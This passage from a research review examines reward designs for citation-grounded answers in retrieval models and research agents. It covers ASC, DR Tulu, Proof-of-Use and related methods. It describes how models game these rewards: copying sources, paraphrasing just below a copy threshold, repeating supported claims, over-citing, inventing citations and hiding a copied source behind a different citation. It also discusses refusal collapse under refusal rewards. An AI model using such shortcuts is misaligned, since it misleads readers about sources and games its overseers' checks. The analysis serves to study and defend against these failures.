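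Under ASC, the six credits have a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.38. Both sentences with p = 0.90 have a positive advantage, whichever answer they are in. The copied, vacuous and unsupported sentences all have the same negative advantage. The grounded sentence with p = 0.60 has a slightly negative advantage because its credit is below the group's average, so ASC sometimes discourages sentences that pass all its tests.

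Pham and colleagues checked how well each type of advantage predicted, on real answers, whether a separate verifier would accept an authored sentence. The correlation was 0.07 for whole-answer advantages and 0.21 for sentence advantages. Sentence advantages are clearly better predictors but still weak, so the training signal for any single sentence is very noisy.

### What the proof covers

Pham and colleagues prove that ASC never reinforces a sentence that fails a test. Such a sentence has a credit of 0. No credit is negative, so the group's mean is at least 0, and subtracting it leaves an advantage of 0 or less. If any sentence in the group earns credit, the mean is positive and every sentence without credit has a negative advantage, the lowest in the group.

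If no sentence earns credit, all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. ASC therefore could not correct a model that copied every sentence in every answer. The untrained models in these experiments did write many sentences of their own.

The proof applies to the advantage, not to what the model does after the update. Reinforcing one sentence can make similar sentences more likely, including copied ones. The KL penalty, which ASC keeps, pulls the model back towards its original amount of copying. A verifier can also credit a sentence by mistake.

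The proof also doesn't limit how many sentences an answer has. The token that ends an answer gets an advantage of 0, so ASC doesn't directly train the model when to stop. The reward in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) adds up the correct claims in an answer and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, because otherwise the model could gain by adding many doubtful ones. Subtracting the group's mean in ASC has a similar effect, because a below-average sentence gets a negative advantage. But ASC has no test for repetition, so a model could state the same fact twice in different words and earn credit both times.

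Scoring sentences separately also ignores how they fit together. *SD-GRPO* (2026) gives separate advantages to the segments of long texts about images. When the segments were closely related in meaning, a blend of segment and whole-answer advantages worked better than either alone. A blend might help research agents write more coherent answers, but it would weaken ASC's guarantee, because a copied sentence in a strong answer could again get a positive advantage.

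### What training with ASC produced

Pham and colleagues trained the same four models as in their comparison of penalties, with the same data and KL weight. The table gives averages over the five question sets before and after training. Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in training, judged which authored sentences were unsupported.

| | Unsupported authored sentences (%) | Own supported sentences | Copy share (%) | Vacuous (%) | Refusals (%) | Words |
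|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7 → 2.9 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28.1 → 22.2 | 27.9 → 13.3 | 4.9 → 0.2 | 97 → 109 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0 → 5.4 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 29.8 → 24.0 | 26.3 → 12.9 | 5.3 → 1.0 | 104 → 111 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9 → 10.9 | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38.0 → 24.8 | 24.2 → 13.7 | 4.7 → 0.7 | 50 → 55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9 → 16.1 | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40.3 → 24.5 | 20.1 → 14.1 | 4.3 → 2.5 | 53 → 56 |

In all 20 combinations of model and question set, the error rate in authored sentences fell, by a median of 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences rose, by a median of 46%. Copying, vacuous sentences and refusals all decreased, so none of the shortcuts that Pham and colleagues' rule is meant to detect appeared under ASC. Exact match on ASQA stayed within one percentage point of its starting value for every model.

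Most of the new sentences seem to have replaced copied and vacuous ones. Answers grew by only 6% to 12%, while the number of supported authored sentences grew by roughly 40% to 70%, depending on the model. The answers covered 46.8% of the reference answers' key points, up from 45.0%, so ASC changed who wrote the supported sentences more than it changed how much the answers told readers.

The share of unsupported sentences in the whole answer, including copied ones, fell in 18 of the 20 combinations when measured with a separate verifier. The two increases were small and not statistically significant. Replacing copied sentences therefore didn't usually make the answer less accurate, even though copied sentences contain fewer errors.

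On three of the four models, authored sentences had an average error rate 0.2 to 1.4 points lower under the sentence reward than under ASC. But under the sentence reward, those models copied more than before training and wrote fewer sentences of their own than under ASC.

Two judges rated ASC's answers about as good as the untrained models', with win rates of 51.0% from Gemma and 49.1% from Mistral. Gemma's win rates ranged from 41.3% for Qwen3.5-4B on ELI5 to 58.0% for Llama-3.1-8B on ClapNQ. Adjusting for length lowered Gemma's overall win rate to 48.9%, but the adjustment also removes some credit for the supported content that made the answers longer.

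The human annotators were more favorable to ASC. They preferred it to the untrained models. When they compared it with GRPO with a KL penalty, they preferred ASC in 28 of 75 pairs and the KL version in 14, and the other 33 were ties.

The most direct evidence that errors fell also comes from human judgments. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, two annotators read one random authored sentence from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which model wrote which. They judged 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 24.8% for ASC (p = 0.01).

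By the annotators' count, the error rate fell by about 25%. By Gemma's labels for the same model and question set, it fell by 38%, from 27.9% to 17.4%. The samples differ, but the automatic figures may overstate the improvement. Gemma's error rates may be lower than the annotators' because it counted a sentence as an error only if it was almost certain that the passages did not support it. The annotators still found a quarter of the trained model's own sentences on these difficult questions unsupported.

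All the evidence for ASC comes from this one paper, and no other group seems to have published a replication. Pham and colleagues used ASC to train Qwen3.5-9B twice and Qwen3.5-4B three times, and every run lowered the error rate on every question set. They trained each Llama model only once, and none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

### Which parts of the method matter?

Pham and colleagues also changed one part of ASC at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives averages over the five question sets.

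| | Unsupported authored sentences (%) | Own supported sentences | Copy share (%) | Vacuous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7 | 2.2 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| ASC | 2.9 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 |
| Without the copy test | 2.5 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 11.2 |
| Without the vacuity test | 4.0 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
| Yes-or-no credit for support | 3.5 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 12.8 |
| Whole-answer advantage | 4.0 | 3.3 | 25.1 | 18.3 |

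Without the copy test, the model copied more than it did before training. Its own sentences had a slightly lower error rate than with full ASC, but it wrote fewer of them. In this experiment, the copy test therefore led the model to write more of its answer itself, but didn't make the model's own sentences more reliable. The additional sentences probably included claims that the model would otherwise have copied because they were hard to reword.

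Removing the vacuity test had its clearest effect on ExpertQA, where the error rate rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. On RAGTruth and ClapNQ, where the untrained model wrote fewer vacuous sentences, the error rate was slightly lower without the test.

The benefit of giving partial credit for support, rather than yes-or-no credit, is less certain. The average error rate was 0.6 percentage points higher with yes-or-no credit, but the two ASC runs differed from each other by 0.4 points, at 3.1% and 2.7%. Still, yes-or-no credit raised the error rate on all five question sets, and its average comes from three runs.

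Replacing sentence advantages with whole-answer advantages increased errors, but the model still copied less than before training and wrote more supported sentences than any other version. Most of the reduction in copying therefore came from giving copied sentences no credit, rather than from comparing sentences with one another. This version also added up the credits in each answer, which favors longer answers and may explain part of the increase in errors.

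### Does the model learn to reword just enough?

ASC's copy test only compares strings of words, so a close paraphrase can earn full credit. One of Pham and colleagues' example answers comes very close to the limit for copying. For the ELI5 question about Linux, one passage called the system "very much like UNIX" and noted its growing popularity "over the last several years". The ASC version of Qwen3.5-9B changed the first phrase to "very similar to UNIX", kept the second, and replaced "has become very popular" with "has gained significant popularity".

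Ten of the 21 words in the model's full sentence are in two five-word matches, "Linux is an operating system" and "over the last several years". Its copy share is 10/21 = 0.48, just below the 0.5 threshold. The untrained model's version kept the word "popular" before the second match, which raised its copy share to 11/21 = 0.52. The first sentence counts as authored and the second as copied, although a reader would hardly notice a difference in how much the model contributed.

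Pham and colleagues checked for this kind of evasion in several ways. After training with ASC, 9.2% of authored sentences had a copy share between 0.4 and 0.5, down from 11.3%. When they lowered the threshold to 0.4 for evaluation, the ASC models still copied a smaller share of sentences than the untrained models in every combination. Near-copies, measured by the longest common subsequence, became less frequent in 17 of the 20 combinations.

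These results are evidence against widespread evasion, but they don't show that the models reworded their sources more thoroughly. The ASC models' answers contained about 30% more authored sentences, so the number of sentences just below the threshold probably changed little. The median similarity between an authored sentence and its closest source sentence was 0.42 both before and after training.

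A larger model, or one trained for longer, might find the gap in the copy test more often. ASC encourages this because the verifier accepts sentences more often when they are closer to the source, and the credit grows with the verifier's confidence.

Replacing the copy test with one based on meaning would not help ASC much, even if the new test measured meaning perfectly, because an accurate paraphrase is supposed to mean the same as its source. The test would need to detect copied sentence structure, which a judge asked a separate question about wording might do. Measures of meaning can also miss reworded copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, on reworded copies of news reports. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of the comparison reports, the embeddings detected between 46% and 75% of the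 copies.

### Answering when it would be better to refuse

Training with ASC made every model refuse less often. Gemma labeled most of the untrained models' refusals correct, but the ASC models answered most of those questions. In Gemma's judgments of 181 such pairs, ASC's answers had a win rate of only 32.3% against the refusals. When both models answered, ASC's win rate was 51.5%.

Only 5.5% of the authored sentences in these answers contained errors, so made-up claims were probably not the main problem. ASC's tests check whether the passages support a sentence, but not whether the sentence helps answer the question. When the passages lack the answer, the model can still earn credit for supported statements about related matters. It can also do so when the passages contain the answer. For example, the ASC version of Qwen3.5-4B correctly answered a question about the tax rate on lottery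 winnings in California, but ended with a sentence about how winners can choose to receive their jackpots.

ASC removes the reward for refusing and rewards supported statements even if they leave the question unanswered. This displacement is new, although small in these tests. Pham and colleagues' rule for shortcuts could not detect it because the rule only counts increases in refusals. Before training, the models refused about 5% of questions, so few answers could get worse in this way. Losing refusals would matter more to users whose questions often have no answer in the retrieved passages.

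Training often reduces refusals even when copying is not an issue. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. Refusals on unanswerable questions fell by more than 80% in some cases. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused only 9% of a set of unanswerable factual questions.

This is because these rewards score a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so trying to answer can only help. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tested a penalty for wrong answers. Its reward gave 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected reward of p − λ(1 − p), which is better than declining when p is above λ/(1 + λ). With small penalties, the model still declined only 1% to 3% of problems, compared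 with 2% before training. With the largest penalty, it declined even problems it had always solved.

ASC corresponds to λ = 0 because an unsupported sentence and a refusal both normally earn nothing. Answering is therefore at least as good as refusing whenever the model has any chance of writing a sentence that earns credit.

Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a reward for justified refusals. One way to do this is to include questions in training that the model should refuse. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of their training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, but its accuracy on five sets of answerable mathematics problems fell by up to 7 points. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards appropriate refusals, but reports that refusals on unanswerable questions and accuracy on answerable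 ones improved together during training.

Results for search agents are less encouraging. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several facts. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they added a reward of 0.05 for refusing, the model refused 99.9% of questions. GRPO's rescaling, which can turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage, probably contributed. Adding unanswerable questions also had unpredictable effects. With 30% of them, refusals rose to 52.2% in one setup but only 1.8% in another, where the model had first learned from a stronger model's searches.

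Zhang and colleagues had more success with a refusal reward that depends on the question. They first estimate the probability p that the model can answer it correctly, treating values below 0.05 as 0.05, and then set the basic reward for refusing to

1 − p^γ

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the method encourages the model to answer. With γ = 0.2, a refusal earns 0.13 if the model usually answers correctly half the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds only 5% of the time. Refusing therefore pays only when p is below about a quarter. A further adjustment lowers the refusal reward when the model refuses more often than expected and raises it when the model refuses too rarely.

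Giving credit only for sentences the model wrote itself had mixed effects on the model first trained on a stronger model's searches. When it gave an answer, it was correct 66.2% of the time, up from 55.9%. But it refused to answer 19.2% of questions, and its accuracy over all questions fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

A similar reward could correct ASC's preference for answering, but estimating p requires questions with known answers. ASC does not need known answers, so it is easier to use for open research questions. A combined method would need another way to estimate whether the retrieved passages answer the question, and a model could learn to exploit errors in that estimate too.

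## What changes when the agent finds its own sources?

Pham and colleagues supplied the passages with every question, so all the answers in a group drew on the same text. A research agent finds its own sources, which gives it more ways to raise a reward for supported claims:

- It can search for pages that already word the answer in a form it can reuse.
- It can copy from one page and cite another.
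- It can attach many citations to one claim.
- It can write notes during the search and copy them into the answer.

### Choosing pages that are easy to copy

In Pham and colleagues' tests, models gained the most from copying when the passages answered the question poorly. An agent that finds its own sources has some control over how well they answer it. If it keeps looking until it finds a page that states the answer outright, its own sentences should be easier to support and it should gain less from copying, though such a page is also the easiest to copy.

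Under DR Tulu's citation reward, citing a press release that announces a trial's conclusion scores the same as citing the trial report, provided each fully supports the claim. The press release is the safer choice, because the agent may have to interpret a table to use the report. An overlap penalty would discourage the agent from copying the press release but not from relying on it.

Training can change which sources an agent uses. *Proof-of-Use* tracked how evenly agents spread their calls over the available search tools. DeepResearcher, an existing agent rewarded only for correct format and correct answers, came to rely on fewer tools as training went on. Those rewards didn't measure whether sources supported the agent's claims, so this result doesn't show that agents learn to seek out pages worth copying.

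Searching also makes the answers in a GRPO group harder to compare. Shao and colleagues sent the same 100 queries to Google twice. The two calls shared an average of 7.7 of their top ten snippets when they were close together and 6.0 when they were a week apart. The eight rollouts for a question also use different queries. One answer may therefore score higher than the others because its search returned a better page, and GRPO then reinforces its writing along with its searching.

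### Which text to compare the answer with

Suppose the earlier sentence about the asthma trial comes from a news article. The trial's abstract has different wording: "In 412 patients aged 18 or over with mild asthma, the new inhaler led to 31% fewer severe attacks after one year." If an agent copies the article's sentence but cites the abstract, a judge would probably find the claim fully supported. The sentence's copy share is 0 when measured against the abstract but 1 against the article.

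An overlap penalty has to compare the answer with everything the agent retrieved, including pages the answer doesn't cite. Otherwise, the agent could avoid the penalty by citing a different page from the one it copied. That would be worse for the reader than copying with an honest citation, because the reader couldn't find where the words came from.

Copying can be harder to detect when the agent reads summaries of its sources. After training, DR Tulu uses Qwen3-8B to summarize long web pages before the agent reads them. An answer that copies such a summary may share few long word sequences with the original page, so a designer who wants to detect the copying needs both the page and the summary.

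The agent's own notes should not count as source text, because reusing its own sentence isn't copying from a source. Comparing the answer with the original pages still catches a sentence the agent copied into its notes and then into the answer. This works only if the training software saves every page, including those that no longer fit in the agent's context. Repeating the searches later would not reliably recover the pages, as Shao and colleagues' test with Google shows.

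There seem to be no published figures for how much computing time these checks take, but DR Tulu's settings allow a rough estimate. Each rollout can contain up to 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words, including search results, so a training step of 256 rollouts contains up to about 3 million words. A program can index every five-word sequence in the sources and look up the answer's sequences in that index. The work then grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so checking a whole step should take seconds.

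The longest common subsequence takes much more computation, because the standard method compares every word of the answer with every word of the sources. For a 2,000-word answer and 10,000 words of sources, that is 20 million comparisons per rollout and about 5 billion per step. A designer could reduce this by comparing each answer sentence only with source sentences that share its rarer words.

Checking whether sources support the claims probably takes more compute. DR Tulu's answers to one set of scientific questions contained about 36 citations each. If every citation needed one call to the judge, a step with 256 such answers would need over 9,000 calls.

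A long search also produces more accidental matches. Among 50 medical snippets, at least one is likely to contain the six-word phrase "patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus". A threshold that works for a few passages could therefore classify too many of the agent's own sentences as copied. Ignoring phrases that occur in many unrelated documents would help, although copying from a press release reprinted on many websites could also go undetected.

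### DR Tulu's citation scores

DR Tulu's citations improved greatly during reinforcement learning. The table gives its scores on SQAv2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation.

| | Citation precision | Citation recall | Rubric | Answer precision | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 | 42.8 | 92.1 | 57.2 |
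| After supervised training | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 72.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 | 98.8 | 88.3 |

The overall score is the average of the other four. Citations therefore account for 11.3 of the 16.0 points that reinforcement learning added.

Without a copy rate, the share of this gain that comes from copying is unknown. The agent may also have learned to choose better snippets, claim no more than they support or attach citations to the right sentences. The earlier formula for the expected reward shows how much copying would be needed to explain the whole rise in precision. If copied sentences are supported 96% of the time, as on ASQA, and the agent's own sentences did not improve, more than 80% of the cited sentences would have to be copies to reach a precision of 90.5. This is possible, since Pham and colleagues' Qwen model ended up copying on that scale,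 but a mixture of causes seems more likely.

The citation reward averages over claims, so an agent can also raise it by repeating a supported claim. If eight of ten claims score 1 and two score 0, the average is 0.80. Repeating one of the supported claims five more times raises the average to 13/15, or 0.87. One of DR Tulu's published answers, about a variant of a gene linked to migraine, has this kind of repetition. It cites the same snippet six times for nearly the same statement, that migraine with ataxia occurs only with certain mutations in the gene.

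The same answer often gives an uncited interpretation and then a cited restatement of the source. Copying only these restatements could raise citation precision even if the agent wrote the rest itself. Shao and colleagues print only the titles of the cited snippets, so the example doesn't show whether the restatements are copies.

### Is it enough to use the citation reward early?

Shao and colleagues tested whether the citation reward was still needed after step 650. They continued training from that point in two runs, one with the reward and one without, and compared them at step 1,300.

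| | HealthBench | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With citation reward | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Without citation reward | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The run without the reward did slightly better on average, which suggests that a developer could use the reward only early in training, so that it encourages copying for less time. However, Shao and colleagues report neither copy rates nor separate citation scores for these runs. Of the four benchmarks, only SQAv2 includes citation quality in the scores shown here. A drop of 5 points in both citation precision and recall would lower its overall score by 2.5 points, so a large loss of citation quality is unlikely unless other parts of the score rose enough to offset it. A slower decline could have gone unnoticed, and citation quality did fall later in the main run.

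The comparison also doesn't measure the citation reward's effect during the first 650 steps, when both runs used it. At 32 questions per step, the agent answered 20,800 questions, counting repeats, which is more than five times as many as in the whole run in which Pham and colleagues' Qwen model learned to copy. If DR Tulu learned to copy during this period, switching the reward off would remove the incentive to copy more but give the agent no reason to stop.

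A separate experiment suggests that the early citation reward had an effect. Shao and colleagues trained an earlier version of the model for 500 steps with one general rubric, which covered comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factuality and coherence but not citations. The SQAv2 score rose by 7.2 points, while the scores on the other three benchmarks fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Better citations are a plausible explanation for the SQAv2 gain, although the training questions were also scientific, like those in SQAv2.

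*Proof-of-Use* gradually shifts weight from its reward for supported answers to its reward for correct ones as the agent answers more questions correctly. When the researchers removed the support reward, training became unstable and often collapsed in its later stages. This is consistent with Shao and colleagues' result, because DR Tulu trained with its citation reward for 650 steps before it was removed, and kept its rubric reward afterwards.

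### Would a copied answer still score well?

None of the following rewards penalizes copied wording, but they differ in whether an agent risks losing reward when it rewords a source.

| | What the reward checks | Does a copied answer score well? | Can accurate rewording lose reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu's citation reward | Each claim against the snippets it cites | Yes | Yes |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | The report against criteria, and its claims against cited sources | Yes, except perhaps on synthesis | Yes |
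| *Chaining the Evidence* | Facts from the question against cited pages | Yes | Hardly |
| *Proof-of-Use* | The agent's response to altered evidence, and its answer against cited evidence | Yes | Yes |

*DEEPRUBRIC* starts with documents instead of a question. A language model divides a broad topic into smaller and smaller questions, each linked to documents that help answer it. The model then writes one research question and a rubric that cover these smaller questions. Factual criteria come with their supporting documents, while logical criteria require comparison or reasoning. An agent can satisfy a factual criterion by copying from its supporting documents. A logical criterion is harder to satisfy by copying, unless one of the sources already contains the comparison.

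Copying would be easier to detect in this setup than in DR Tulu. The agent searches a fixed local collection during training, so a designer could index all of it once. The designer could also give the judge the documents attached to each factual criterion, whereas DR Tulu's rubric judge receives no sources.

*Chaining the Evidence* largely avoids penalizing rewording, because the judge doesn't check whether the pages support the agent's own sentences. Suppose the question is "In which city was the founder of the company that made the first electric kettle born?" Before training, a language model breaks it into three facts with blanks for the names:

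- Company A made the first electric kettle.
- Person B founded company A.
- Person B was born in city C.

A judge finds the names in the agent's answer, puts them into the three facts and checks whether the cited pages support each one. The supported facts must also form a chain that leads to the final answer. With o equal to 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f as the share of facts that pass, divided by the highest share in the group, the reward is

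reward = 0.7 × o + 0.3 × o × f

A correct answer with two of the three facts supported earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9 if another answer in the group has all three. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well its citations support it.

The judge checks the same three facts whether the agent copies its sources or rewords them, so copying brings almost no advantage. But the reward ignores errors elsewhere in the answer. The reward also requires questions with a known short answer and a chain of facts leading to it, which most research questions lack. On BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, the 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 24.8%, compared with 18.9% for one rewarded only for correct answers. BrowseComp tests whether the agent found the right facts and doesn't measure how it writes a report.

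*Proof-of-Use* tests whether the agent's judgment of its search results depends on their content. After each search, the agent answers "yes" or "no" to whether the results were helpful and cites the useful ones. The training software then replaces the cited results with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of a "yes" falls. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.20, the agent receives a reward of 0.75. If the agent answered "no", the software instead inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards a rise in the probability of a "yes".

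This test detects agents that ignore their evidence, which is nearly the opposite fault from copying. It doesn't check whether the final answer changes. Even if it did, an agent that copies would pass, because its answer changes whenever the source does. To detect copying, a test would have to reword a source without changing its meaning and check whether the answer's wording changed with it.

### Citing many sources for one claim

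DR Tulu's citation reward does little to discourage unnecessary citations. The judge is given all the snippets that a claim cites as one combined text. An extra snippet can add missing support, and the judge will probably still rate the combined text as relevant if any part of it is. An agent that can't identify the source of a claim could therefore cite every snippet on the subject.

Evaluators who count citations without checking them could add to this incentive. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, without information about whether the cited works existed. The preference model chose the output of post-trained models (those trained further after initial language modelling) 86% of the time. Holding the number of citations fixed showed that this preference was for more citations.

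Naboulsi also used 900 questions about law, science and medicine to test whether language models invent sources when a user asks for them. Across 12 model versions, asking for citations increased invented ones by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. A control prompt for an equally long answer showed that length alone did not explain the increase.

Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". The study did not change any reward during training, and the models may just have been following the instruction to cite something. Fake citations were also expected to be concentrated on the most tempting questions, but they were not. For a research agent, invented sources are easier to prevent than copying, because software can check each cited ID against the list of retrieved documents. Both DR Tulu and *Proof-of-Use* include this check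 in their rewards.

Real but unnecessary citations need a different safeguard. *Chaining the Evidence* reads at most 20 cited web addresses per answer, which limits the gain from citing more but does not penalize the first 20. Zhang and colleagues, whose agent can also decline to answer, subtract a score for irrelevant citations. They standardize three scores within each group of answers and combine them:

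advantage = 2 × outcome + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

Coverage measures how fully the cited documents contain the facts needed for the answer. Redundancy is 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 before standardizing, depending on how many citations are irrelevant. Coverage has three times the weight of redundancy, so citing a document that may be irrelevant is often still the better choice.

A penalty on redundant citations doesn't discourage copying, since neither citation score depends on the answer's wording. It could also make copying harder to trace. If an agent copies a sentence from one page but already cites another that supports the same fact, citing the first page may count as redundant, which gives the agent a reason to leave it out.
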